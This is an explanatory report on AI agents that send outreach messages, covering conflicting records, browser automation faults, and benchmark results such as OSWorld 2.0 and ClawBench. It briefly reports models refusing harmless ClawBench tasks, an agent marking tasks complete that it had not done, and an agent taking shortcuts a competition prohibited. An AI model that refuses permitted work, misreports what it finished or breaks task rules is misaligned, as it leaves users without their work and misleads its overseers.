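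An agent can also send a single message to people who should have received separate ones, even if every address and the text are correct. In July 2026, Xiao Ma described a case in which three lawyers ended up in one email thread. Someone who contacts several lawyers about the same matter may want to compare their fees and advice, and usually doesn't want them to know about each other.

The organiser's agent could make the same mistake by putting all 140 email recipients into one request. This would save 139 calls, but it would also show everyone the full guest list, and anyone who declined with "reply all" would write to the other 139. Approving the instruction "send this invitation to these 140 people" wouldn't prevent this, because the instruction doesn't clearly rule it out. A simple limit in the harness that rejects any invitation with more than one recipient would prevent it.

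### When the records disagree

Before sending a reminder, the agent has to find out who has replied and who has asked not to hear from the organiser again. That information is often spread across several places. Suppose the organiser also uses a sending platform, a program that sends emails and reminders on a schedule. On the Monday after the invitations go out, the records for Berg might look like this:

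| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Contact list | Invited last Monday, no reply |
| Sending platform | Invitation accepted by her mail server, reminder due today |
| Mailbox | An email from her private address on Thursday, asking for no more messages |
| Calendar | Her refusal of the calendar invitation on Friday |

An agent that checks only the contact list or the sending platform will remind Berg about an event she has already declined, against her explicit request. The platform is working correctly, but it may match replies by address, and she replied from an address it had no record of.

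Several recent tests examine whether agents can handle conflicting records. *KC-Bench* (2026) gives a personal assistant an expired and a current record for the same person, and the user asks it to use the expired one. In *Era by Eon* (2026), two customer databases list different amounts for the same deal, and the agent has to work out which record the company relies on. The answer is in the data, for example in a note that names the official record, but nothing directs the agent to it.

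Strong models still make mistakes on such problems. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) describes a case in which a revised memo corrected an interview count from 43 to 34 and added a new row with the value 23, while a separate page still showed 32. When asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the test, gave the corrected interview count, 34. An agent could similarly find Berg's latest email and overlook the sentence in which she opts out.

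Search tools can cause an agent to miss replies because a mailbox search may return only the first few. Styles and Miller saw a model receive a search's maximum of five results and assume there were no more. If 20 specialists had replied, the other 15 would appear not to have answered. Google's tool for searching Gmail also returns only a snippet of each message, so the agent needs another call to read the full text. A snippet might include "Thank you for the kind invitation" but cut off before "please remove me from your list".

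Agents can also cause records to disagree. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 40 deliberately difficult tasks involving tools such as email, calendars and reminders. In 95.4% of failed runs, the agent left out an update, completed only part of it or made it in the wrong place. For the workshop, an agent might accept a specialist's new arrival time by email without changing the guest list.

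The organiser could decide in advance which record to trust for each question, such as the mailbox for replies and the sending platform for scheduled messages. For reminders, it is safer to use a stricter rule that stops the agent from writing if any record shows a reply or an opt-out. Someone will occasionally miss a useful reminder, but that is a smaller mistake than pestering a person who has asked the organiser to stop. An opt-out should also cover the networking site, or the agent may continue to message the person there.

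The agent should check the mailbox for a reply just before sending each reminder. If it checks only at 9 a.m. and then spreads 100 reminders over the day, a specialist who replies at 11 a.m. could still get a reminder at 4 p.m.

### A hands-free campaign

*Week 17 Flop* (August 2026), by Lilach Bullock, describes many of these problems. Bullock let AI build and run a cold email campaign with as little human checking as possible. The AI gathered contacts, checked addresses, helped write the emails, connected the software and monitored the results. The campaign used 21 mailboxes on seven domains. This is one practitioner's account, and Bullock sells help with AI to businesses, so she benefits from the conclusion that they need it, but she gives unusually specific details about what went wrong.

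Only a few of the faults look like model errors. In the clearest case, the AI saved the word "there" as the first name of 2,766 contacts. More than a thousand emails therefore began "Hi there", followed by a reminder that the recipient had spoken to Bullock before. The software accepted the word because it was valid text for that field.

Configuration errors did more obvious damage. One mailbox sent an email under the name Tom Parker, and a recipient replied "Hey Tom." Several others displayed a stock photograph of a bearded man next to Bullock's name. The largest error came when Bullock changed an email sequence that was already running. The sending platform treated it as new and sent the opening email to more than 500 people a second time.

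Six people who had replied were still in line for follow-ups, including one who had paid and one who had said no. Bullock attributes this to a missing rule that any reply should stop the sequence, rather than to a failure to pass information between programs. The emails also had no unsubscribe link, because she had assumed the platform would add one, though recipients could still opt out by replying.

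The hand-over errors occurred where one part of the system depended on information from another. Replies came in through the sending platform, but Bullock answered them in Gmail, so the platform's report listed 53 people as waiting for an answer they had already received. Nine contacts were in two campaigns at once because each campaign checked for duplicates only within its own list. They received one message saying they had bought from her before and another saying they had never worked together. The script that forwarded replies to her main inbox crashed 23 times and at first could not retry.

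It isn't entirely clear which errors came from the model and which from the configuration, because the AI did much of the configuration. For instance, its setup had no step for sorting replies, so 85 went uncategorised. A better model might have included that step or asked whether Bullock wanted one. But better writing would not have removed the photograph or stopped the second round of opening emails. A person using ordinary scheduling software could have made some of the same mistakes, and Bullock had no comparison campaign to show whether AI made them more common.

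Bullock now recommends sending a test email through the whole system, opening it as a recipient would, and replying to it. For the workshop, the organiser could add a personal address to the list before any specialist receives an invitation. Each mailbox needs its own test, because a message sent from one wouldn't show that another has the wrong name.

The duplicate sends resulted from a change made after launch, so a test email before launch couldn't have caught them, although Bullock suggests it would have. Her other new rule deals with that problem. Instead of editing a running sequence, she now copies it and moves only people who haven't yet received anything into the copy. A test email could also miss the "there" mistake if the test contact had a correct first name. Counting how often each first name appeared would have exposed the mistake before the first email went out.

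## Operating a website through the browser

The organiser's agent has to use the networking site in a browser to reach the 60 specialists without a public email address. Sending an email takes one tool call, but sending a message through the site may take a dozen actions, any of which can fail. Often the model chooses the right button, but the harness clicks somewhere else or misreports the result.

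### Observe, decide, act, observe again

On each turn of the agent's loop, the harness captures the current browser page for the model, which chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing into a box. The harness carries out the action, waits for the page to respond and captures the page again.

The new observation is important because a website doesn't return a clear result the way a mail tool does. After clicking "Message" on a profile, the agent has to look for a message box to find out whether the click worked. If it looks too soon, the box may not have opened yet, and a second click could close it.

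*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes a browser agent that came second in a competition to find information on live websites. Han divides each pass through the agent's loop into four stages: the harness has to read the model's reply correctly, carry out the intended action, report what happened, and show the model what it needs next. A fault at any stage can look like bad reasoning by the model. For instance, a model that keeps retyping a name may seem confused when the harness is sending the keystrokes to the wrong place.

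The loop also uses many tokens, the fragments of text or image that a model processes. Each step of Han's agent used about 10,600 input tokens, mostly because the harness sent the five latest screenshots every time. If a message took 12 steps, 60 messages would use about 7.6 million input tokens.

Errors also accumulate across steps. If each step worked 99% of the time and the agent never recovered from a failure, about 11% of the 60 messages, or roughly seven, would fail. Agents do recover from many failed steps, but only if they detect the failure.

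### Page structure or screenshot

An agent can observe a page in two main ways. It can read the page structure, a text description of the page's elements that browsers maintain for screen readers, or it can look at a screenshot. In a page structure, part of a profile might look like this:

```
41  heading  "Jonas Lind"
42  button   "Message"
43  button   "Connect"
```

The model can then output a command for the harness to click element 42. When given a screenshot, it usually outputs the coordinates of a point instead. Matching the intended action to the right element or point is called grounding.

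| | Page structure | Screenshot | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Labels and types of elements, including those further down the page | The visible part of the page, including images and layout | Labels and layout together |
| What it can miss | Unlabelled buttons, drawings, and which element is on top | Anything off screen, and the exact position of small targets | Elements that have no label and are off screen |
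| What it costs | More on long pages | A similar amount for any page | Slightly more than the page structure alone |

The page structure is much shorter than HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page. In one example from *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), a form field took more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines of page structure. Vardanyan founded a company that makes a browser agent, and the paper draws on about a year of running it.

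An agent that reads the page structure depends on the labels that developers provide. According to *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026), about 43% of the elements that needed a text description had none in the newer collection of interfaces it examined. The figure was 73% for input controls, or 69% if hint text counts as a label. Some of the unlabelled elements may have been decorative images that needed no description. Still, an agent that reads only the page structure could easily find a message box but not know what the paper-plane button beside it does.

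A screenshot would show the paper plane. Screenshots are also available for any program with a visible interface, which is why the benchmark *OS-Omni* (2026) uses them by default. Their main weakness is imprecision. Vardanyan reports that when he tested OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025, its agent sometimes took several minutes to pick a date from a calendar whose cells were 24 pixels wide. He inferred from its behaviour that it relied on screenshots.

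Adding a screenshot to the page structure uses few extra tokens. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 330 office tasks, such as filling in forms and sorting lists. With GPT-5.1, the page structure took about 6,700 tokens per step, the page structure plus a screenshot took 7,400, and the full HTML took 56,700. Screenshots alone can use even fewer tokens. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) lists a 2024 system that used about 1,200 tokens per step, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for agents that read text. Han's agent used far more because it kept sending old screenshots, so the total depends heavily on how much history the harness includes.

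In Enomoto and colleagues' test, the stronger models did better with more detail about the page. GPT-5.1, with a high reasoning setting, completed 55.8% of tasks with the page structure, 59.7% with a screenshot added and 73.3% with HTML. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, completed 46.4% with the page structure but only 27.6% with HTML, partly because it tried to use elements that didn't exist.

For outreach, the extra HTML is probably not worth eight times as many tokens. With it, GPT-5.1 improved mainly at filtering lists, sorting them and reading charts, and did slightly worse at filling in forms, which is closer to writing a message. HTML might still help the agent filter search results. It also reduced the number of clicks blocked by other elements, perhaps because the HTML in this test showed which elements were on top. Enomoto and colleagues did not test screenshots alone.

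Vardanyan's agent reads the page structure by default and takes a screenshot when something is missing or unclear. Using the page structure makes approval gates easier to build, because the harness can detect a request to click an element labelled "Send" and wait for the organiser's approval. If the model gives only coordinates, the harness first has to look up which element is at that point.

### One invitation, from search to Send

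Suppose the agent has to invite Jonas Lind, a hydrologist it can reach only through the networking site. Much of what could go wrong has already happened with other agents. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 335 confirmed failures in 40 open-source programs that let a model operate websites, desktop computers or phones.

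**Opening the site.** The agent starts in a browser where the organiser is already logged in. If the login has expired, the site shows a sign-in page, and a careless agent might type "Jonas Lind" into the username box. The agent should stop and ask the organiser to sign in. Agents don't always detect that they have lost access. Shao and colleagues describe agents that kept clicking and taking screenshots after their remote computer had stopped responding.

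**Searching.** The search box may still contain the previous specialist's name, in which case the agent searches for two people at once. One program in the fault study reused an old search box this way. Han found that the model sometimes added a stray formatting code to its reply, which the harness then typed into the search box. This affected 15 of 305 runs. Han could score 13 of those, and 12 failed.

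If the search returns several people called Jonas Lind, the agent may filter by country. Browsers draw some dropdown menus outside the page, so these menus don't appear in the agent's screenshots. In one of Han's tasks, the model clicked the same menu nine times and then gave up. Han fixed this with a separate action that sets the option directly.

Pages often change after the agent observes them. A panel of suggested contacts might load above the results and push them down, so that a click meant for one person opens another's profile. Selecting elements by number from the page structure doesn't prevent this, because element 42 may be "Message" in one observation and something else in the next. Vardanyan's harness gives each observation a version number and refuses any action that refers to an outdated observation.

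A pop-up that appears late, such as a privacy notice, can also cover the "Message" button. The page structure may still list the button, so the agent keeps trying to click something it can't reach. Conversely, one program that Shao and colleagues studied did not click an element because something covered its centre, although other parts were still clickable.

**Finding the message box.** Some sites put part of a page in a frame, which is a separate page embedded in the main one. Han found that some frames did not respond to ordinary clicks. In other cases the click worked, but Han's harness checked only the main page and reported no change, so the model abandoned an action that had succeeded. The harness now checks the frame too.

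Keystrokes go to whichever box is active. If the agent's click misses the message box by a few pixels, it could type the whole invitation into the search box or, worse, into an open conversation with another specialist. Han's agent entered the same text more than once in 15 of 70 development tasks. It now has a single action that selects the box, clears it, types the text and reads it back.

The instructions in the software that Han started from told the model to end its text with a line break to submit it, but the harness never pressed Enter. This affected 79 of 356 typing actions. The obvious fix in a search box is to press Enter, but in many chat boxes that sends the message. A harness that pressed Enter at every line break could therefore send Lind the greeting "Dear Dr Lind," without the rest of the message.

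The fault study includes a case very similar to the organiser's. A user asked an agent to send a greeting on WhatsApp. The agent typed the text correctly, but when it tried to click Send, it clicked its own small, transparent status window, which was in front of the button. The message was never sent.

**Checking the result.** The agent should look for the new message in the conversation and confirm that Lind's name is at the top. An empty message box is weaker evidence, because the text could have disappeared when the page reloaded. The agent can also check too soon. One program reported success before the screen had finished updating, so the model's next observation still showed the old state.

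### When the model is right and the click is wrong

Han's clearest example of a grounding error came from image resizing, not the model's judgement. The harness took screenshots 1,920 pixels wide, but the model's provider shrank them to about 1,440 pixels before passing them to the model. The model gave coordinates for the smaller image, and the harness used them on the full-size page. Every click therefore landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges. If "Message" had been 1,200 pixels from the left, the agent would have clicked at 900, where "Connect" might have been.

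After Han corrected the scale, the agent clicked within 5 pixels of three targets it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. It completed 20 of 24 test tasks, up from eight, including all eight it had completed before. That version of the harness included other changes too, but Han attributes most of the gain to the corrected clicks.

The agent's official competition score then rose from 31 to 57 out of 100 over four submissions in five days, all using Claude Opus 4.6. The first submission already included the corrected clicks, so the later gains came from other changes, such as better handling of frames and text boxes. Han estimates that about seven of the first ten points gained came from finishing more tasks before time ran out, rather than from greater accuracy.

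This is good evidence that the harness matters a lot, but it is one developer's experience with one model. The tests of individual fixes covered one to 24 tasks, and the websites could change between runs. The tasks involved finding information, so they don't show how often an agent would send a message correctly.

Shao and colleagues' study suggests that such faults are common. They sorted the failures by where in the loop they began:

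| Where the failure began | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observing the page | 26.3% | The agent can't tell that another window covers the button |
| Choosing and controlling the next step | 31.0% | The agent repeats an action that has no effect |
| Carrying out the action | 24.5% | The agent types before it has selected the chat box |
| Reporting the result | 18.2% | The harness reports success before the page has changed |

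In 119 of the 335 cases, the program did the wrong thing without crashing or stopping. An organiser would find these failures hardest to notice.

The percentages don't show how often an agent fails in normal use. Shao and colleagues began with about 2,000 problem reports, confirmed 99 faults, and then looked for each one in the other programs. This is a sensible way to measure how widespread a fault is, but it counts a fault that ruins every tenth message the same as one that ruins every thousandth. They examined open-source programs as they stood on 1 January 2026, and commercial products may be more reliable.

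### Pages that change

Most tests of browser agents use sites that behave predictably. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents perform when sites behave unpredictably. The researchers built ten websites with 149 tasks, and made a normal version and six altered versions of each site. They then ran eight models on all the versions. The agents received both screenshots and HTML. Each task had several checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a required field.

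| Change to the site | Average share of checkpoints passed | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9% | 62 |
| Misleading or redundant page code | 49.8% | 64 |
| Clicks and typing that fail at random | 46.1% | 67 |
| Elements moved, rotated or resized | 45.8% | 64 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 73 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31.3% | 87 |
| Some buttons need a double click, with no explanation | 26.2% | 91 |

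Human testers passed every checkpoint in all seven versions and averaged only seven to ten steps. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since overtaken these, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the scores.

Agents coped fairly well when each action had a 35% chance of failing at random, because trying again often works. Trying again doesn't help when a button needs a double click. Some agents repeated the same useless action until they ran out of steps, and others gave up early. Few real sites would suddenly require double clicks, but a networking site could easily move "Message" into a menu, and an agent that kept clicking the old position would have the same problem.

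Telling the model that an action had no effect may not stop it from repeating the action. Han added notes saying this to ten tasks in which the agent was stuck. The model acknowledged the notes but kept repeating itself, and all ten tasks still failed. Shao and colleagues found poor checks on progress in 26 of their 40 programs. A limit in the harness is more dependable, but a crude one can do harm. When Han made the agent stop after six steps without a change, the rule rescued no tasks and ended one that would have succeeded. For outreach, the harness could pause after two unsuccessful attempts to press Send and ask the organiser to look.

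Redesigns seem to be harder for agents that rely on screenshots. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) built six versions of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each styled after a different period of the web. An older version might have a search box at the bottom of the page, while a modern one might have only a search icon. The content and the 231 goals stayed the same. Among the open-source agents they tested, those using screenshots were more vulnerable to the changes. Agents that read text also became fragile when trained on only one version.

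In *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) asked users to submit tasks and mark the steps where agents went wrong. Pop-ups were a recurring problem, so the researchers gave five models 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which displayed a privacy notice. DeepSeek-R1, which couldn't process images, never detected the notice, yet it marked tasks as complete more often than any other model.

Seeing the page is no longer the main obstacle for agents. All the models in StressWeb could process screenshots, but pop-ups still lowered their performance by about 11 percentage points. Those pop-ups varied in what they required and how they worked. Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) report in *WAREX* that agents usually handle a pop-up correctly when it simply has a close button.

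Users in Anupam and colleagues' study also disliked it when agents went straight to a web address without searching first, which could lead to a site that was harder to use. In a follow-up with 100 trivia questions, the agents mostly searched. By 2026 the concern had shifted to shortcuts. An early version of Han's agent went directly to a web address 692 times in 70 tasks, and 58% of its correct answers came from shortcuts such as search engines and the sites' data interfaces. The competition prohibited these shortcuts, so Han removed the agent's ability to go directly to an address.

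The organiser has no reason to forbid direct navigation altogether. The agent can skip the search by opening Lind's profile from an address saved during the research stage, but it shouldn't guess the address from his name.

### Connections that fail

Even a familiar page can fail to load. Kara and colleagues simulated such failures by placing a program between the agent and the website to delay pages, replace them with error messages or hold back the scripts that make buttons work. This let them add faults to three existing benchmarks without changing the agents or the sites. In the main experiments, all the agents used GPT-4o, now an old model.

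On 660 tasks from the WebArena benchmark, the agents' success rate fell from 12.4% to 3.7% with network errors and to 5.3% with server errors. The agents tended to give up, taking about three steps per task instead of 12.6. Instructing them to refresh the page after a temporary error raised the success rates to 7.1% and 9.0%, respectively.

The same instruction had different effects on two other benchmarks. On WebVoyager, which uses live websites, network errors cut the success rate from 42% to 2%, and the instruction restored it to 41%. On REAL, a set of 112 tasks on copies of popular sites, including LinkedIn, the success rate fell from 17% to 4.5% and the instruction didn't help. An organiser therefore can't assume that one extra line in the prompt will make an agent handle a bad connection.

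Training may work better. In the 2026 journal version of *WAREX*, Kara and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on examples of agents recovering from these faults, and its recovery rate rose by 88.9% in relative terms.

Refreshing is also riskier for outreach than for the tasks in these benchmarks. It is harmless while the agent is searching for Lind, but if the connection fails just after the agent clicks Send, the agent can't tell whether the message was sent and, as with a mail tool, could send a duplicate. The agent should refresh the page and check the conversation before it types anything again.

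### Why people still use the browser

Browser automation can fail in many ways, so a suitable tool is usually a better choice for sending messages, but often none exists. Most websites have no public interface for other programs, as Tham, Garcia and Hahn (2026) point out in *Internal APIs Are All You Need*, and those that do may require registration or approval. A connector can also lack the one action the organiser needs, such as sending.

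A browser agent can also work in a session where the user is already logged in, as Vardanyan's agent does. The organiser doesn't have to apply for access or set up a connection, and can watch the agent and take over if something looks wrong.

This convenience gives the agent a lot of access. When the organiser links a mailbox, the mail service can limit the connection to reading or sending. A logged-in browser session generally lets the agent do everything the organiser can do on the site, which could include editing their profile or removing contacts. The harness has to set any narrower limits.

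### Calling the site's underlying interface

When a person presses Send on a website, the page usually sends a structured request to the site's servers. A third option is for the agent to learn the form of that request and make it directly, without finding any buttons. Tham and colleagues argue that agents should do this wherever possible. Their system, Unbrowse, records the requests that sites make during normal browsing and shares instructions for making them with other agents. Tham works for the company behind Unbrowse.

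A test on 94 websites compared Unbrowse with an automated browser. Once Unbrowse had learned a site's requests, it took 0.95 seconds on average, while the browser took 3.4. The browser followed a prepared script, with no model deciding what to click, so the time saved over a browser agent could be larger. Learning a new site took 12.4 seconds on average and worked for 18 of 20 sites.

All of these tasks involved retrieving information. Sending messages is harder to support because it is harder to test. Unbrowse rechecks its instructions every six hours, but only for requests that read data. It can't confirm that a recorded "send message" request still works without sending somebody a message. A site can also change its internal interface without notice, since it never promised outsiders a stable one.

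Tham and colleagues also acknowledge that logins expire and that some need a person to complete them. The speed advantage was much smaller on heavily protected sites, and the method fails on sites that block all traffic from outside a browser. They call using the method on sites that haven't agreed to it a legal "grey area". A direct request could also skip a warning the page would have shown, for example that the organiser has already written to Lind. For messages from the organiser's own account, an official tool is a much better choice than an undocumented request.

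### Making sites readable by agents

Website owners could remove some of these problems. For *Designing Agent-Ready Websites for AI Web Agents*, Elnaffar and Rashidi (2026) built two versions of the same online shop. One was an ordinary site, and the other had clearer button labels, machine-readable product data, and dates showing how current the information was. Three models attempted five tasks ten times on each version, for 300 runs in total.

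The agents fully succeeded in 49.3% of runs on the ordinary site and 89.3% on the improved one, and the average number of steps fell from 9.3 to 6.5. The largest gains came from extracting and comparing product details, where the new data would help most. Success at finding a store policy rose only from 73% to 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A networking site would probably benefit more from a button whose label names the recipient, such as "Send message to Jonas Lind", than from product-style data.

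*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* notes that better labels also help people who use screen readers. A more ambitious proposal, webMCP, would let a page offer its actions to agents directly, such as a tool for sending messages, so the agent wouldn't have to work out where to click. But a company that wants fewer automated messages on its networking site has little reason to make them easier to send.

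The workshop organiser should use the mail connector wherever there is an email address. If the networking site allows agents, an agent could open each of the other 60 profiles and fill in the message, leaving the organiser to click Send. The organiser can then check the name above each message before sending it.

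## Measured success rates and repeatability

On several demanding tests of office and computer work, the best agents now complete about half of the tasks in full. Their scores are much higher when unfinished tasks earn partial credit, and lower when an agent must succeed at the same task every time. Which figure matters to an organiser depends largely on whether someone can correct the agent's work before a specialist sees it.

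### Full completion, partial score and pass^k

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, defines full completion as the percentage of tasks in which every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints that the agent passes per task. Suppose a task is to invite one specialist and has ten equally weighted checkpoints, such as the right recipient and the right date. An agent that gets only the date wrong earns a partial score of 90% for the task but nothing towards full completion.

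Partial scores are useful for comparing agents that rarely complete a task. They are also a reasonable guide to how useful a drafting assistant is, because the user can correct a wrong date in a few seconds. They are a much weaker guide to unsupervised sending, because an invitation with the wrong date might score 90% but be much less useful than that score implies.

Neither measure shows whether the agent would do as well next time. For that, researchers use pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k separate runs. They run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for the task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes:

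```
pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The test score is the average over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so its pass^3 is 47%, even though it succeeds 80% of the time.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in k runs, and it gives much higher scores. Only two of the ten runs failed, so any group of three includes a success and pass@3 is 100%. This measure suits code that automatic tests can check, because a programmer can discard the failed attempts. In outreach, a failed attempt may already have reached the specialist, and a later success doesn't undo it.

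### Long tasks on OSWorld 2.0

Full completion rates and partial scores differ widely on long tasks. *OSWorld2.0* (2026), by Mengqi Yuan and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong's XLANG Lab, introduced a test of 108 tasks in desktop programs and on websites hosted by the researchers. The tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld. The tasks quoted by Steel.dev, which collects published results, include submitting an expense claim and selecting a hotel suite, where the agent must stop before the user enters personal information.

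Scores have risen quickly since the test appeared in June 2026.

| Model and source of the score | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, the benchmark's authors | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Snorkel AI | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, Snorkel AI | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
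| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI, on a subset that works offline | Not given | 72.6% |

Three of these rows come from *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard run by Snorkel AI, which helped develop the test. The top entry, Claude Opus 5, fully completed 44.3% of tasks and had a partial score of 77.7%. Completed tasks account for 44.3 points of that score, and the other 33.4 come from the 55.7% of tasks it failed. On average, Opus 5 satisfied about 60% of the checkpoints in a task it failed. The same calculation for Opus 4.8 in June gives about 43%. Agents are completing more tasks and getting further with those they fail.

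An outreach agent that fails partway through a mailing can leave more work for the organiser than one that fails at the first login. If it stops 60% of the way through, the organiser has to work out who received an invitation before anyone can finish the job.

Full completion rates and partial scores can also rank agents differently. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Opus 5 with a "high" reasoning setting fully completed 36.9% of tasks and had a partial score of 68.9%. With the more thorough "xhigh" setting, full completion fell to 33.3% while the partial score rose to 73.1%. An organiser who wants finished work might prefer "high", while one who intends to check everything might prefer "xhigh". However, a gap of a few tasks could easily be due to chance.

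Allowing the agent more steps has a similar effect. When the limit rose from 300 steps to 500, Claude Opus 4.7's partial score increased from 39.8% to 49.1%, but its full completion rate rose only from 13.0% to 13.9%. GPT-5.5 fully completed 13% of tasks whether it had 150, 300 or 500 steps. Evidently, the agents often got a requirement wrong and did not fix it when given more steps.

*OSWorld2.0* attributes most failures to agents losing track of constraints, missing information that arrived during the task, guessing when they could have asked the user, and skipping checks, rather than to errors in clicking or coding. Agents had the most trouble when success depended on facts that the screen did not show. An outreach job has all of these difficulties. For example, a specialist may decline while the agent is still sending messages, or the organiser may have mentioned a week ago that one guest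 should hear from her personally.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones that produced these results, and they may fail for different reasons. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of response times, Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a higher partial score. But OpenAI did not publish a full completion rate, which an organiser would need to know before leaving Astra to work alone.

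### The same model with different scores

Small differences between companies' OSWorld 2.0 scores mean little, because test conditions vary so much. Claude Opus 5 alone has at least five published partial scores.

| Source and conditions | Partial score |
|---|---|
| Snorkel AI, highest entry | 77.7% |
| Anthropic's September announcement, according to Tabbit | 75.4% |
| Anthropic's average over five runs, according to Steel.dev | 70.6% |
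| The benchmark's authors, on the offline subset, in OpenAI's comparison | 70.2% |
| Snorkel AI, lower entry | 68.3% |

Snorkel AI's two entries both used the maximum reasoning setting and let the model request several actions at once, but their full completion rates differed, at 44.3% and 31.4%. Steel.dev notes that a new release of the benchmark in August changed some tasks and their grading. This may explain much of the gap.

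Anthropic's own figures shifted too. In the summer, it reported a partial score of 66.1% for Claude Fable 5 and 70.6% for Opus 5. In September, when it announced Fable 5.1, it reported 72.9% and 75.4% for the same two models. Neither model had become more capable, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 results, which probably accounts for the increase of five to seven points. That increase is about as large as many of the gaps between rival models.

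Companies also summarise their runs differently. Google reported the best of three runs for Gemini 4 Argon, while Anthropic reported the average of five for Opus 5. The best of several runs is usually higher than their average, and neither figure shows how often the agent completed the same task in every run.

Snorkel AI's OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard had no entry for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra in early December, so the evidence for these newest models comes from other tests. In Snorkel AI's summary of Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a test of long professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 47.5% and Fable 5.2 scored 46.9%. In September, OpenAI had reported 59.3% for the older GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam. The newer Astra is unlikely to be worse, so the revised test is probably harder.

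In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried the two models and four others on actual work from Epoch AI, and none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. That standard is demanding, and research differs from sending invitations, but the result is a useful caution against relying only on rising benchmark scores.

### Submitting forms on live websites

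Most tests avoid letting an agent commit the user to something, such as a purchase, because real orders would be expensive. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 153 everyday tasks, such as booking appointments and applying for jobs, on 144 real websites and blocked only the final request that would have committed the user.

For each task, the researchers recorded a person completing the work. The person then identified the request that would place the order or submit the application. When an agent later tried to send that request, a browser extension captured its contents and blocked it. Everything before that point happened on the live site. The extension blocked the right request in every human run.

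This makes ClawBench the closest of these tests to pressing Send on a networking site. It tests whether the agent reaches the final step with the right information in the right fields, but not whether the site would have accepted the request, because the site never receives it.

The models were current in April 2026:

| Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1% |
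| GLM-5 | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 3.3% |

Zhang and colleagues describe several recurring causes of failure. Websites blocked the agents as bots or asked them to verify themselves. The agents' typing and mouse movements also looked unnatural. Some models refused harmless tasks because the consequences seemed too serious, and others filled in everything and then stopped before submitting.

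An agent that fills in 60 messages and leaves the organiser to click Send would fail all 60 under ClawBench's rules, even though a careful organiser might want it to stop there. Such caution may partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lower than the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, though this can't be confirmed from the scores alone. All eight models also used the same harness, OpenClaw, which may have suited some better than others.

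Newer models have replaced both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so these percentages are a poor estimate of what agents can do now. Sonnet 4.6 fully completed at most 9.3% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, where Opus 5 has reached 44.3%. A current model would probably do much better on ClawBench too, particularly at filling in long forms. Better reasoning is less likely to help when a website blocks automated visitors. ClawBench excluded tasks that required an identity check or a code sent to a phone, so ordinary web use may involve more of these barriers than the test did.

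The results for individual task categories are based on too few tasks to support strong conclusions. GLM-5 completed 38.1% of the work-related tasks and Sonnet 4.6 completed 19.0%, although Sonnet 4.6 did better overall. These percentages imply that the category has about 21 tasks, so the difference is four tasks.

### When the grader is wrong

In ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually judged whether a run succeeded by comparing it with the human recording and the captured request. Zhang and colleagues then asked people to grade the runs of two models. The human graders agreed with the automatic grader on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's.

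The second figure is misleading because, unless the published numbers contain an error, the automatic grader and the people agreed only on runs that both considered failures. The grader passed ten of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the people passed 13, and the two disagreed about 23. Since ten and 13 add up to 23, they can't have passed any of the same runs.

High raw agreement is easy to achieve when nearly every run fails. Here, a grader that failed every run without looking would have agreed with the human graders 91.5% of the time.

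The grader did much better on Sonnet 4.6's own runs. It passed 51 and the people passed 53, including 47 that both passed. The model was slightly stricter than the people overall, even though it was grading itself.

For GPT-5.4, the totals were fairly close, at 6.5% and 8.5%, because the mistakes in each direction nearly cancelled out. That is acceptable for a benchmark that only needs an overall rate, but an organiser who knows that about ten invitations went wrong still needs to know which ones.

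More detailed grading may help. *Odysseys*, by Jang, Koh and colleagues, tests agents on the live internet with 200 long tasks based on people's real browsing sessions, such as comparing products on several sites. Each task has a list of specific items for the grader to check. These item-by-item grades agreed with human judgement better than the common method of asking a model for a verdict on the whole run.

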